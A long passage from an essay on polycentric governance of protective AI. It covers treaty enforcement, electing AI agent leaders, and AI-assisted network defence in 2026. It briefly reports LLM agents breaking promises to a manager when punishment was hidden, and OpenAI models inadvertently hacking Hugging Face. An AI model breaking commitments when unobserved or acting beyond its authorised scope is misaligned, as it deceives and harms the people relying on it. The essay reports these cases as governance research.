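Auditors can increase the chance of discovering abuse. They would need to see records of whom a system had watched, what it had blocked and who had given the orders. They should also answer to the people under protection, because commons did well when their monitors answered to the users. Some records would have to stay secret for a time, since an attacker could use a list of gaps in protection. A centre could publish the number and type of its interventions promptly and the details later. Security-cleared auditors from several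 countries could see everything immediately.

Some experimental evidence suggests that open enforcement encourages honesty. In Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, groups of five AI agents chose how much to give to a common fund, and a manager could reward or punish them. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, agents run by Claude, GPT-4o and Grok always kept their promises about how much to give. When punished agents were not told who had punished them or why, these models broke between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent of their promises. Qwen broke about 21 per cent under both conditions. The differences are small, each version had only five trials, and the test measured only the honesty of the agents under the manager, so it does not show whether openness also makes managers more honest.

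Rival centres have a further advantage over auditors because they can collect their own evidence. If one agency claims that a city must close because of an outbreak, another agency that samples the same sewage can check the claim. Borah's lying king had no rival who could check his claims in this way. This check fails if the rivals collude.

*Gradual Disempowerment* raises a deeper objection to relying on institutions to check each other. The influence that lets one institution correct another can also let it corrupt the other, as when companies lobby governments to act against the public interest. Institutions also all face the same pressure to replace people with cheaper and faster AI, so courts, auditors and rival agencies could become less responsive to people at the same time. One defence is to require some human judges, inspectors and guards even when AI would be cheaper, though competing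 states will be tempted to drop such rules.

Removing leaders from office has had mixed results among AI agents. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents manage a shared resource for up to six cycles. Groups that elected a leader each cycle survived 129 per cent longer than groups with no leader and 35 per cent longer than groups with a fixed leader. Voters usually chose candidates instructed to care about the group, and the most selfish candidates often received no votes.

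However, a good fixed leader could do better than elections. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, those with a permanent cooperative leader harvested a total of about 221 units, compared with 179 for groups that held elections. Groups with a permanent competitive leader harvested 101 and usually exhausted the resource in the first cycle. Elections mainly protected these groups from being stuck with a bad leader. Relying on a single guardian carries the same risk, but people might not survive a bad guardian to choose another.

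Seyedin and colleagues found much less turnover. Groups made up of a single model never replaced their manager in any of their 27 elections, and groups of different models replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Opponents split their votes among several challengers, so the incumbent could win without majority support. When the job carried a salary, three models that had not offered favours for votes began to do so. The mixed groups cooperated almost all the time and may have had little reason to want a new manager, so low turnover doesn't prove that the elections failed. The difference in candidates between the two studies also matters for protection. Faulkner and colleagues gave theirs different characters and had them publish their plans, whereas voters in Seyedin and colleagues' single-model groups were choosing among near-copies.

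Removing a protective centre also requires a replacement that is ready to start. People will hesitate to dismiss an abusive protector if dismissal would leave them open to attack, and the protector can exploit that fear. If two independent centres already cover each territory, one can continue while the other centres replace the one they have dismissed. The dismissed centre must also lose its actual power. Other centres could hold some of the access keys its AI systems need, and these keys could expire every few weeks, so a protector that refused to go would soon be unable to run those systems.

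## Common rules without a supreme enforcer

A court can order a nuclear-armed state to pay for an abuse, but it has nobody to send if the state refuses. Every common rule in a polycentric system faces the same difficulty, including the bans on activities that could kill billions. The strongest argument for a single authority starts here. In Bostrom's work it has four steps:

1. Some technology may let one careless or hostile party devastate the world.
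2. Every territory must then have policing good enough to stop such a party.
3. Some states will refuse to provide it.
4. Only an authority above states can compel them.

Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits of such an authority would outweigh its dangers. It would have to suppress acts that almost everybody condemns and settle disputes that could end in devastation, but it would not need to make states cooperate on anything else. He adds that a superpower strong enough to impose a rescue plan in an emergency would suffice if this were the only consideration.

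### Testing the argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where one ball might be a technology that a single party could use to devastate the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that this makes invention look random. He argues that engineers build new technologies out of neighbouring ones, so researchers could map what is possible, identify dangerous inventions in advance and avoid developing them. Even a rough map could help, just as a mechanic with a rough idea of how a car's parts fit together can usually find a fault that most drivers can't. Ćirković means this to add to Bostrom's proposals, and Bostrom partly agrees. He already advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example.

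But a good map would also help an attacker. Bostrom gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who in the 1930s wanted colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear chain reactions. Few would listen unless he explained his reasons, but explaining them would spread the idea. A map could delay a dangerous technology and show which defences to build first, but it could not guarantee that nobody would ever build the weapon.

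Other critics of the hypothesis argue that most dangerous technologies have antidotes, such as vaccines, and that faster research in more fields would find them sooner. Speed alone helps less than this suggests. Suppose 100 inventions remain, including one deadly invention and its antidote, and they arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the deadly one has a 50 per cent chance of coming before the antidote. If they arrive in batches of ten, the chance is still about 45 per cent. Faster research would also shorten the wait for the antidote, but this would help only people who survived until it arrived. Working on antidotes first would help much more. Bostrom recommends this, but warns that it offers no lasting solution if destruction stays easier than protection however far technology advances.

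**Policing in every territory.** Ćirković also argues that harsh policing could create the attackers it aims to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how real people become violent, though the mechanism is plausible. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the effect would have to be large to change the risk much. If halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation cuts the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it would add only about as much, and a tenfold increase would add roughly three times that.

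Attacks can also be prevented without watching everybody. Bostrom's wording allows for other mechanisms, provided they prevent misuse almost perfectly. When a dangerous technique first appears, it may work only in a few specialised laboratories, and screening their staff could reduce the risk for several years. Screening would stop working once the ingredients and skills were widespread. Intense policing in every territory is therefore needed against cheap, simple weapons, but much less so against others.

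Policing does little when the state itself is the danger. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He thinks stronger domestic control could as easily raise the risk of such wars as lower it.

**States that refuse.** A government that leaves a gap in its defences against pandemics endangers its own people, which gives it a reason to cooperate. History suggests that this reason is often not enough. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. Scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced the danger and, by Bostrom's figures, could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A state might also refuse on principle, because its constitution protects privacy. Even if every government is eventually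 willing, an early supporter may change its mind before the last holdout joins.

The record includes some success. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. But nobody should plan on every state agreeing.

Creating an authority above states is the weakest step, because states that refuse to police their own citizens would presumably also refuse to create a body that could force them to do so. Someone would have to persuade them or conquer them. Persuasion might produce an ordinary treaty just as well, and an attempt at conquest could start the war that the authority was supposed to prevent. A state may accept a restriction if it binds all rivals at once, but a treaty among equals can also do that if something makes states comply with it.

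Critics add that a government with the power to solve a problem may lack the motive. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels within their own borders, though no foreign state forces them to. A world government might serve a narrow group. To stay in control, it would also want advanced weapons and AI surveillance, two of the things people fear most. Bostrom himself suggests that it might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone who tried to break away.

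His best reply is that a sudden danger would leave no time to negotiate. But states can agree beforehand on how to respond without giving one body command of every response.

### The dilemma for polycentric theory

The surviving part of the argument sets a demanding standard. Nearly every territory needs reliable protection against some technologies, and some governments will not want to provide it. This creates a dilemma for polycentric theory. If common rules need a final enforcer, that enforcer can overrule every centre and is therefore the single guardian again. If they do not need one, something else has to make the centres comply.

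Vincent Ostrom's answer is that officials enforce a constitution against one another. This relies on courts, police and voters who mostly accept the same constitution, and rival states have much less in common.

Punishing broken promises is also not enough. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, drawing on earlier work by Hovi and colleagues, explains that countries need incentives to accept deep commitments, to stay in the treaty and to do what they promised. Countries may all comply with a treaty simply because it requires very little of them.

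People who are free to create their own penalties often choose not to. In an experiment reported in *Learning from regulatory failure*, groups shared a pool of resources and could discuss how to manage it. Of these groups, 96 per cent agreed on a plan to conserve it, but only a third set up penalties. Groups with penalties conserved a median of about 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the others, and those that coordinated their penalties did best. More cooperative groups may have been readier to adopt penalties, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result fits the commons research, in which users often enforced the rules themselves.

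### Why voluntary promises fall short

Barrett (2016) argues in *The Paris Agreement* that climate negotiators keep relying on voluntary contributions even though each country does better by contributing nothing. He considers the international system very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, which means helping countries settle on an outcome that each prefers once the others have chosen it.

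*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a simple model to show how countries can fail to supply a public good that would benefit them all. Each contribution is worth β to every country, and a country that contributes nothing saves α. The problem arises when α is greater than β but smaller than β multiplied by the number of countries. Suppose there are ten countries, with α = 5 and β = 2. If all of them contribute, each receives 20. If only one holds back, it receives 5 + 18 = 23. Each country gains 3 by holding back whatever the others do, so none contributes and each ends up with 5.

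Asking countries to announce and review their promises does not change these incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea in an experiment described in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Players had to put enough chips into a common pot to avoid a catastrophe, but they knew only the range in which the required number lay. They agreed on a target and then pledged individual amounts. According to Barrett, a review of the pledges led groups to set higher targets and promise more, but they did not contribute more. Governments could respond the same way to a pledge-and-review system for AI safety.

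### Agreements backed by trade

Trade is easier to protect than a public good because it takes place between pairs of countries. If one country raises tariffs on another, the second can retaliate without hurting anybody else. But a country that stops cutting emissions to punish one free rider harms everyone. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore ask what happens when members of an agreement contribute to a public good, trade freely with one another and impose tariffs on outsiders.

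The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" of this kind, assuming that outsiders would not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg find this hard to believe. If outsiders can retaliate, the agreement either fails or has a tipping point.

Suppose that a trade war between any two of the ten countries costs each of them 1. A country that joins alone is in a trade war with all nine others and gives up the 3 it would have saved by not contributing. If five others have already joined, joining means four trade wars instead of five. That saves only 1, less than the 3 it gives up. If seven have joined, joining means two trade wars instead of seven, which saves 5 and makes joining worthwhile. Both universal membership and no membership are therefore stable, and no country wants to be among the first to join.

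A treaty can remove this obstacle by taking effect only when enough countries have signed. In the example, if the threshold were eight, each of the eight signatories would gain by staying and the remaining two would gain by joining, so no higher authority would have to order them to.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment, groups voted on whether to link trade to the public good. One rule let a single vote impose the link on everybody, while the other required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups attempted the link more often under the single-vote rule, but more of those attempts failed, and groups did better overall under the majority rule.

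Real treaties have worked this way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, bans members from trading CFCs, the chemicals that damage it, with non-members. Some countries joined, which led others to join. CFCs also warm the planet, and Barrett reports that the protocol cut greenhouse gas emissions by four to five times the amount that the Kyoto Protocol aimed for but failed to achieve. MARPOL, the agreement against oil pollution at sea, set a technical standard for tankers. Coastal states had reason to bar ships that didn't meet the standard from their ports, and a tanker that can't enter ports is of little use to its owner.

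Members of a biosecurity or AI agreement could similarly sell DNA synthesis machines, advanced chips or cloud computing only to countries that admit inspectors. This would work only if the members controlled something that outsiders need and cannot easily make. Exclusion gives outsiders a reason to learn to make it, so the pressure may weaken over time.

A larger problem is that a country may accept the penalty and stay outside the agreement. A few holdouts did limited damage to the ozone layer, because every tonne of CFCs that others avoided still helped. In a weakest-link task, one holdout can endanger everyone, and a tariff it is willing to pay does nothing to protect them. Restrictions on dangerous equipment are more useful here than general tariffs because they limit what the holdout, or a terrorist on its territory, can do.

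### When the catastrophe enforces the agreement

Some agreements need no sanctions, because breaking them would bring disaster on the country that broke them. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) explains this with an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. In each group, six players received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

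The players could not talk to one another, and Barrett thinks a treaty would have solved their problem because "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." Suppose all six agree to give €20 each and one withdraws. The other five would do best to lower their combined contribution to €84, leaving the sixth to pay the missing €36 or face probable ruin. Each of the five would keep €23.20, and the sixth, after paying, would have €4 instead of the €20 it would have kept under the treaty.

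This works only if countries know the threshold at which the danger begins. When they are unsure, each extra contribution lowers the chance of disaster only a little, and free riding becomes attractive again. In Barrett's model, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be barely affects coordination, but uncertainty about the threshold usually destroys it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports a similar pattern in laboratory groups, which can avoid a known threshold but almost always cross an uncertain one. Even an uncertain threshold, however, produces more cooperation than none at all.

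Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its developers lose control of it, or how many laboratories can work on dangerous pathogens before one has a fatal accident. Governments can agree on a limit well below the probable danger threshold, which gives them something definite to coordinate on. But a developer that slightly exceeds this limit will probably suffer no harm and may earn a great deal of money, so the agreement would still need inspections and penalties for violators.

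### Many small enforcers or one large one

Someone has to pay for inspections and penalties, and each country would prefer that others did. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) models whether local or global institutions handle this second free-rider problem better.

In their model, 100 actors form groups of four. An actor can contribute a tenth of its endowment to preventing a disaster. If fewer than three members of a group contribute, everyone in it risks losing what they have left. Some contributors also pay a small tax to fund a body that fines free riders. A local body covers one group and needs one of its four members to pay the tax, while the global body covers everybody and needs 25 of the 100 to pay. Actors tend to copy those who are doing better and occasionally change their behaviour at random.

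| Chance of disaster if a group falls short | Groups that reach the target, with one global body | Groups that reach the target, with local bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

Once the threat of fines from the global body has led everyone to contribute, those who pay the tax that funds it do slightly worse than those who do not, so fewer people pay. When fewer than 25 people pay, the fines stop everywhere and free riding returns. Local bodies can also lose their funding, but some survive while others fail. At the higher level of risk, most groups cooperate even without fines, so the choice of enforcer matters little.

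These figures support many centres less strongly than they appear to, because the model compares many weak enforcers with one weak enforcer. Its global body depends on voluntary payments, whereas a single guardian, such as a world government, could collect taxes by force.

Disaster also strikes each group separately, whereas in a weakest-link task all 25 groups would have to succeed. If their successes were independent, a 56.6 per cent success rate would give less than one chance in a million that all would succeed. Even the rates in the second row would give only about a 54 per cent chance with local bodies and 30 per cent with a global one. Local enforcement does better in both cases, but not well enough to guard against a catastrophe that one failure can cause.

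In *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, Bodnar and Salathé (2012) found that whether sanctioning bodies can maintain a larger commons depends strongly on how far their sanctions extend. A national regulator can fine a laboratory at home but not one abroad, even though a pathogen from either could reach its citizens. Overlapping inspection rights would extend each regulator's reach without putting one of them in charge.

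Cooperation may also grow where nobody can punish anyone. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019) models actors who know only how well they and others are doing in the game. In one big coalition, everyone receives the same benefits but contributors give up more, so free riding always looks better and cooperation collapses. With many overlapping coalitions, a contributor's effort makes its coalitions more successful on average, and others can see the difference. More actors then join, and more of them contribute.

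The model assumes that all actors are equally powerful and that each behaves the same way in every coalition it joins. But the United States and China are far more powerful than most states, and a government that reports outbreaks honestly might still cheat on AI. The result supports starting with several small agreements that have visible benefits, but it is weak evidence that the great powers will restrain themselves.

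Rewards may be a better starting point than penalties. In the model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, rewards work best while few actors cooperate, and penalties become useful later. The same paper notes that punishment is very hard to use in international agreements. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* models local groups that vote on whether to use rewards or penalties, and finds more cooperation than under earlier designs, especially when the risk is low. A biosecurity agreement could first pay for safer laboratories and guarantee members a share of vaccines, then add trade restrictions once most countries had joined.

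### One AI institution or several

States could apply these lessons through one global body for AI or through several. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined the history of other international institutions and found advantages to both approaches.

A central body can prevent rules from contradicting one another. The Montreal Protocol, though successful, encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut such gases. No environmental authority could overrule either group, and countries took decades to amend the protocol to limit HFCs. Attending one body's meetings is also cheaper than attending ten, which matters to small states and charities that cannot send experts to every meeting.

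But central bodies are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. A later round with 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. AI could change radically in that time. Cihon and colleagues expect particular trouble where, as with AI, a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do.

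A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit later attempts. Several institutions would all have to fail at once to do the same damage, which could happen if they relied on the same AI models or the same few experts. Powerful states have an advantage under either arrangement, because they can afford to be present everywhere and can move a dispute to whichever forum suits them. Forum shopping sometimes helps, as when campaigners who could not get a ban on landmines in one forum pursued it in another and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, although most of the largest military powers never joined.

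Every treaty has to balance wide membership against strict rules. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a "critical mass" of important countries could adopt strict rules on one issue at a time. This resembles Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping point, and both face the obstacle that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization. Barrett and Dannenberg think the WTO's past rulings suggest that it would view trade restrictions more favorably if many countries had agreed on them than if one country had imposed them.

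Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be best, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. They advise watching whether existing institutions contradict each other, and whether they cooperate and fill gaps without prompting. For a polycentric system, the comparison supports having one agreed text for the few rules that must not conflict and several bodies to apply it.

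### Which rules for AI exist

By early December 2026, governments had agreed on very few common rules for the most capable AI systems. The closest thing to a binding one is a regional law, the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act reaches foreign companies because they want European customers, much as port access made the tanker standard effective, but it does not cover developers that sell nothing in Europe.

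The agreements between the two leading AI powers are mostly agreements to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, without giving details. In its account of the meeting, China called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, so inspectors have no written commitment to check.

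On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Their preferred measure was perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

Jared Kaplan of the rival company Anthropic replied four days later. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He added that a limit based on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

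Barrett's work helps explain both the appeal of the proposal and Kaplan's objection. A number everybody can check would replace an unknown threshold with a known one, which is what coordination needs. But if developers can make a model more dangerous without changing the number, they will have coordinated on the wrong threshold. Several measures, with independent testers who keep some of their tests secret, would be harder to manipulate but would leave more room for dispute about whether a developer had crossed the limit.

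| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What would make parties comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on biological weapons | Treaty in force since 1975 | Complaints to the UN Security Council; the treaty has no inspectorate |
| European duties for the most capable AI models | Law in force | Fines and access to the European market |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Announced | Each side's interest in hearing from the other |
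| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Described by a US official; no written text | Nothing specified |
| Limits on AI capability | Proposed by OpenAI's leaders | Not settled |

Chip makers and cloud companies could provide some of the missing enforcement. Cihon and colleagues point out that a few companies and countries control most of the world's computing power and AI expertise. If these suppliers refused to serve developers that broke an agreed limit, most developers would have to comply. This would give the governments of the supplying countries great influence over everyone else, so other centres would need a say in deciding who had broken the rules and a way to appeal.

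Supply restrictions would not compel a great power that could make its own chips. Between two such powers, the best available substitute for an enforcer is reciprocity, which also protects trade. Each side keeps its promise because the other can respond in kind. Each would slow AI development only as long as it could see the other doing so. Inspections would have to reveal cheating before the cheat gained a decisive lead. If a few months of secret work could produce such a lead, resuming development in response would come too late.

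## A working case: AI in the defence of computer networks

Defenders of computer networks have worked without a supreme enforcer for almost forty years. Companies, government agencies, universities and volunteers each look after their own systems and help one another when an attack spreads. Since the spring of 2026 some of them have used AI models that find thousands of software flaws, so this field is probably the largest trial so far of protective AI used by many centres.

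### The response teams

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It did so far more often than he had intended, and so many copies ran at once that machines slowed down or stopped. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Some administrators disconnected their machines to protect them, and so missed the fixes that others were sending. FIRST, the association of response teams that grew out of this period, says in its own history that the reaction was isolated and uncoordinated, with much duplicated effort and conflicting solutions.

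Within weeks, DARPA had paid for a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Department of Energy soon set up a team, and others followed, each with its own purpose, budget and users to protect. Differences in language, time zone and technical convention made it hard for the teams to work together. In October 1989 a second worm spread through computers at NASA and the Department of Energy, and in 1990 the teams created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST, to improve communication among themselves.

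FIRST cannot order its members to do anything. Teams join voluntarily, and existing members have to vouch for them. Its common rules mostly concern information. Under one, the sender of a warning marks it with a colour to show how widely recipients may share it. Another sets a scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws, on which 7 and above counts as "high" and 9 and above as "critical". If a team leaks confidential warnings, others may stop sending them to it, which they can do without going to court.

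The British computing institute BCS traces the later growth in *Transforming cyber incident response*. FIRST had European members by 1992 and 442 members from 90 countries when BCS wrote, a number that has since risen. In Britain, the health service and the Ministry of Defence had their own teams, while two bodies with wider responsibilities merged into the National Cyber Security Centre. Some work moved to a larger organisation and the rest stayed where it was, as with American police departments and their crime laboratories.

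The network of defenders has a weak point in its shared infrastructure. Defenders identify flaws by their numbers in CVE, a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE runs under a contract funded by the American government. Hundreds of independent teams depended on that single contract, which came within a day of lapsing in April 2025 before the government extended it.

### Who can fix what

In *Hacking the Planet, the Dalai Lama, and You*, Craig and Shackelford set out to apply Elinor Ostrom's approach to technical flaws in the internet, which they thought nobody had explicitly done before. They examine how people might manage flaws in protocols and code better by acting at several levels. The way this work is divided gives the idea some support. The engineers who maintain a shared protocol have to agree on how to correct it, while a program is usually corrected by the people who wrote it.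 Neither correction protects a computer until its owner installs it. A world agency for computer security would still depend on all three groups.

Shackelford's later article, *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks* (2016), treats both as collective action problems. The comparison works well when owners skip updates to save trouble, but less well when one neglected machine exposes an entire network.

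The response to Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, depended on both experts and the owners of infected computers. The worm infected millions of Windows machines and made each one check a changing list of web addresses for instructions. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the registries that assign web addresses formed a working group. No member had authority over the others, but together they blocked or reserved the addresses in advance. Conficker's creators then raised the number of possible addresses from 250 a day to 50,000, so the group had to enlist registries in about a hundred countries. The group largely kept the creators from using the infected machines, but millions stayed infected for years because their owners never cleaned them.

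A paper summarised by The Living Library examined the response to Conficker along with the security of internet routing, which also has no overarching authority. It concluded that both cases cast doubt on the claim that security concerns necessarily lead to more hierarchy or a larger role for governments. The response to Conficker supports that conclusion for blocking an attack, which a group of experts could mostly do themselves. It provides weaker support for tasks that require millions of people to act.

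### A powerful model for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable of finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Anthropic instead gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists the initial partners as the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic said that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders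 needed to act first.

Among other flaws, the model found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash machines over a network. OpenBSD's developers fixed it, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported at the time of the launch that 99 per cent of the thousands of serious flaws still needed attention, and that Anthropic had not said how many it had confirmed.

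Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Finding flaws had once been the slowest part of the work, but the delay now came from checking them, telling the people responsible and writing patches. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company is gradually shifting its support towards those later steps, including getting the patches installed.

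Older customs for reporting flaws were not designed for such numbers. Whoever finds a flaw normally tells the software's maintainers in private and publishes it after a deadline, which is 45 days at CERT/CC and 90 at Google's research team Project Zero. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might handle one report in that time, but not a hundred. Publishing on schedule would then reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, while waiting longer would leave users unaware of them.

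Anthropic decided who could use the model and on what terms. The original agreements kept partners from publishing what they found, but in May the company allowed them to publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The think tank IAPS calls the programme "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* and describes it as limited to a few major technology companies. A hospital or a small country could benefit when a partner repaired software that it used, but had no vote on which software to repair first.

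Outsiders checked some of Anthropic's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was more capable than earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of security benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe after its release.

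In June the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence. It concluded that the model's ability to turn a flaw into a working attack was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and well beyond that of GPT-5.5. The improvement in finding flaws was harder to judge because spending on the search had also risen sharply, and the extra spending might account for some of the ten thousand discoveries.

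Seven months is also a rough guide to how long restricted access could keep defenders ahead. In early September, less than five months after the launch, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in computer security. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its strongest security capabilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI thus became the second supplier with its own list of approved users.

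Protective AI had also caused some of the problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that used AI, and called for collective action (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

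### Hurried patches and the November outages

Repairs can also cause failures. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration. The aviation agency's network fault grounded flights across the United States for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

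The outages are only partly connected with AI. Microsoft blamed its outage in part on a server upgrade and said that AI was not responsible. The clearest link is at the NSA, where the director of national intelligence said the failure resulted from efforts to patch flaws that AI had found. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a general race to patch flaws before hackers can use them, which can itself cause glitches. Goldstein, in a commentary for company boards, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026), finds it more frightening that the outages were not attacks.

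Faster discovery could lead to more outages even if nobody became careless. If one patch in a thousand causes a serious failure, an organisation that installs 100 patches a year would expect one such failure every ten years, but with 10,000 patches it would expect ten a year. Hurried testing would raise the number further.

Owners can limit the damage from a faulty patch by installing it on a few machines first. Separate owners get some of this protection without planning it, because they update at different times and later ones can learn from earlier ones' problems. Requiring everyone to install each patch on the same day would close security gaps sooner, but one faulty patch could then disable everyone's machines at once, as a CrowdStrike update did to its customers' machines in 2024. Common rules might therefore set a deadline for installing a patch and let each owner choose the day.

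### The dispute over cryptography

Much of the internet's encryption relies on a few mathematical methods, so a weakness in one can expose everyone who uses it, whichever company wrote their software. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances by researchers using Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

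More serious findings remained secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, the main American agency for code-breaking and eavesdropping. Officials asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it.

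VandeHei could not establish that all the companies agreed, but two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined in calling for a faster transition. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends more on being able to replace an algorithm quickly than on faith in any one algorithm.

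Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. They did not mention a pause, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

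The NSA was meanwhile considering proposals to require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what customers could ask commercial models to do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings, according to Geo News. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026).

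The companies' own account gives some support to Soghoian's objection. If two laboratories found such weaknesses separately within a few months, others with similar models probably can too. Keeping the methods secret may still be useful for a year while people replace the old encryption, but pausing the search would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that an adversary had already found.

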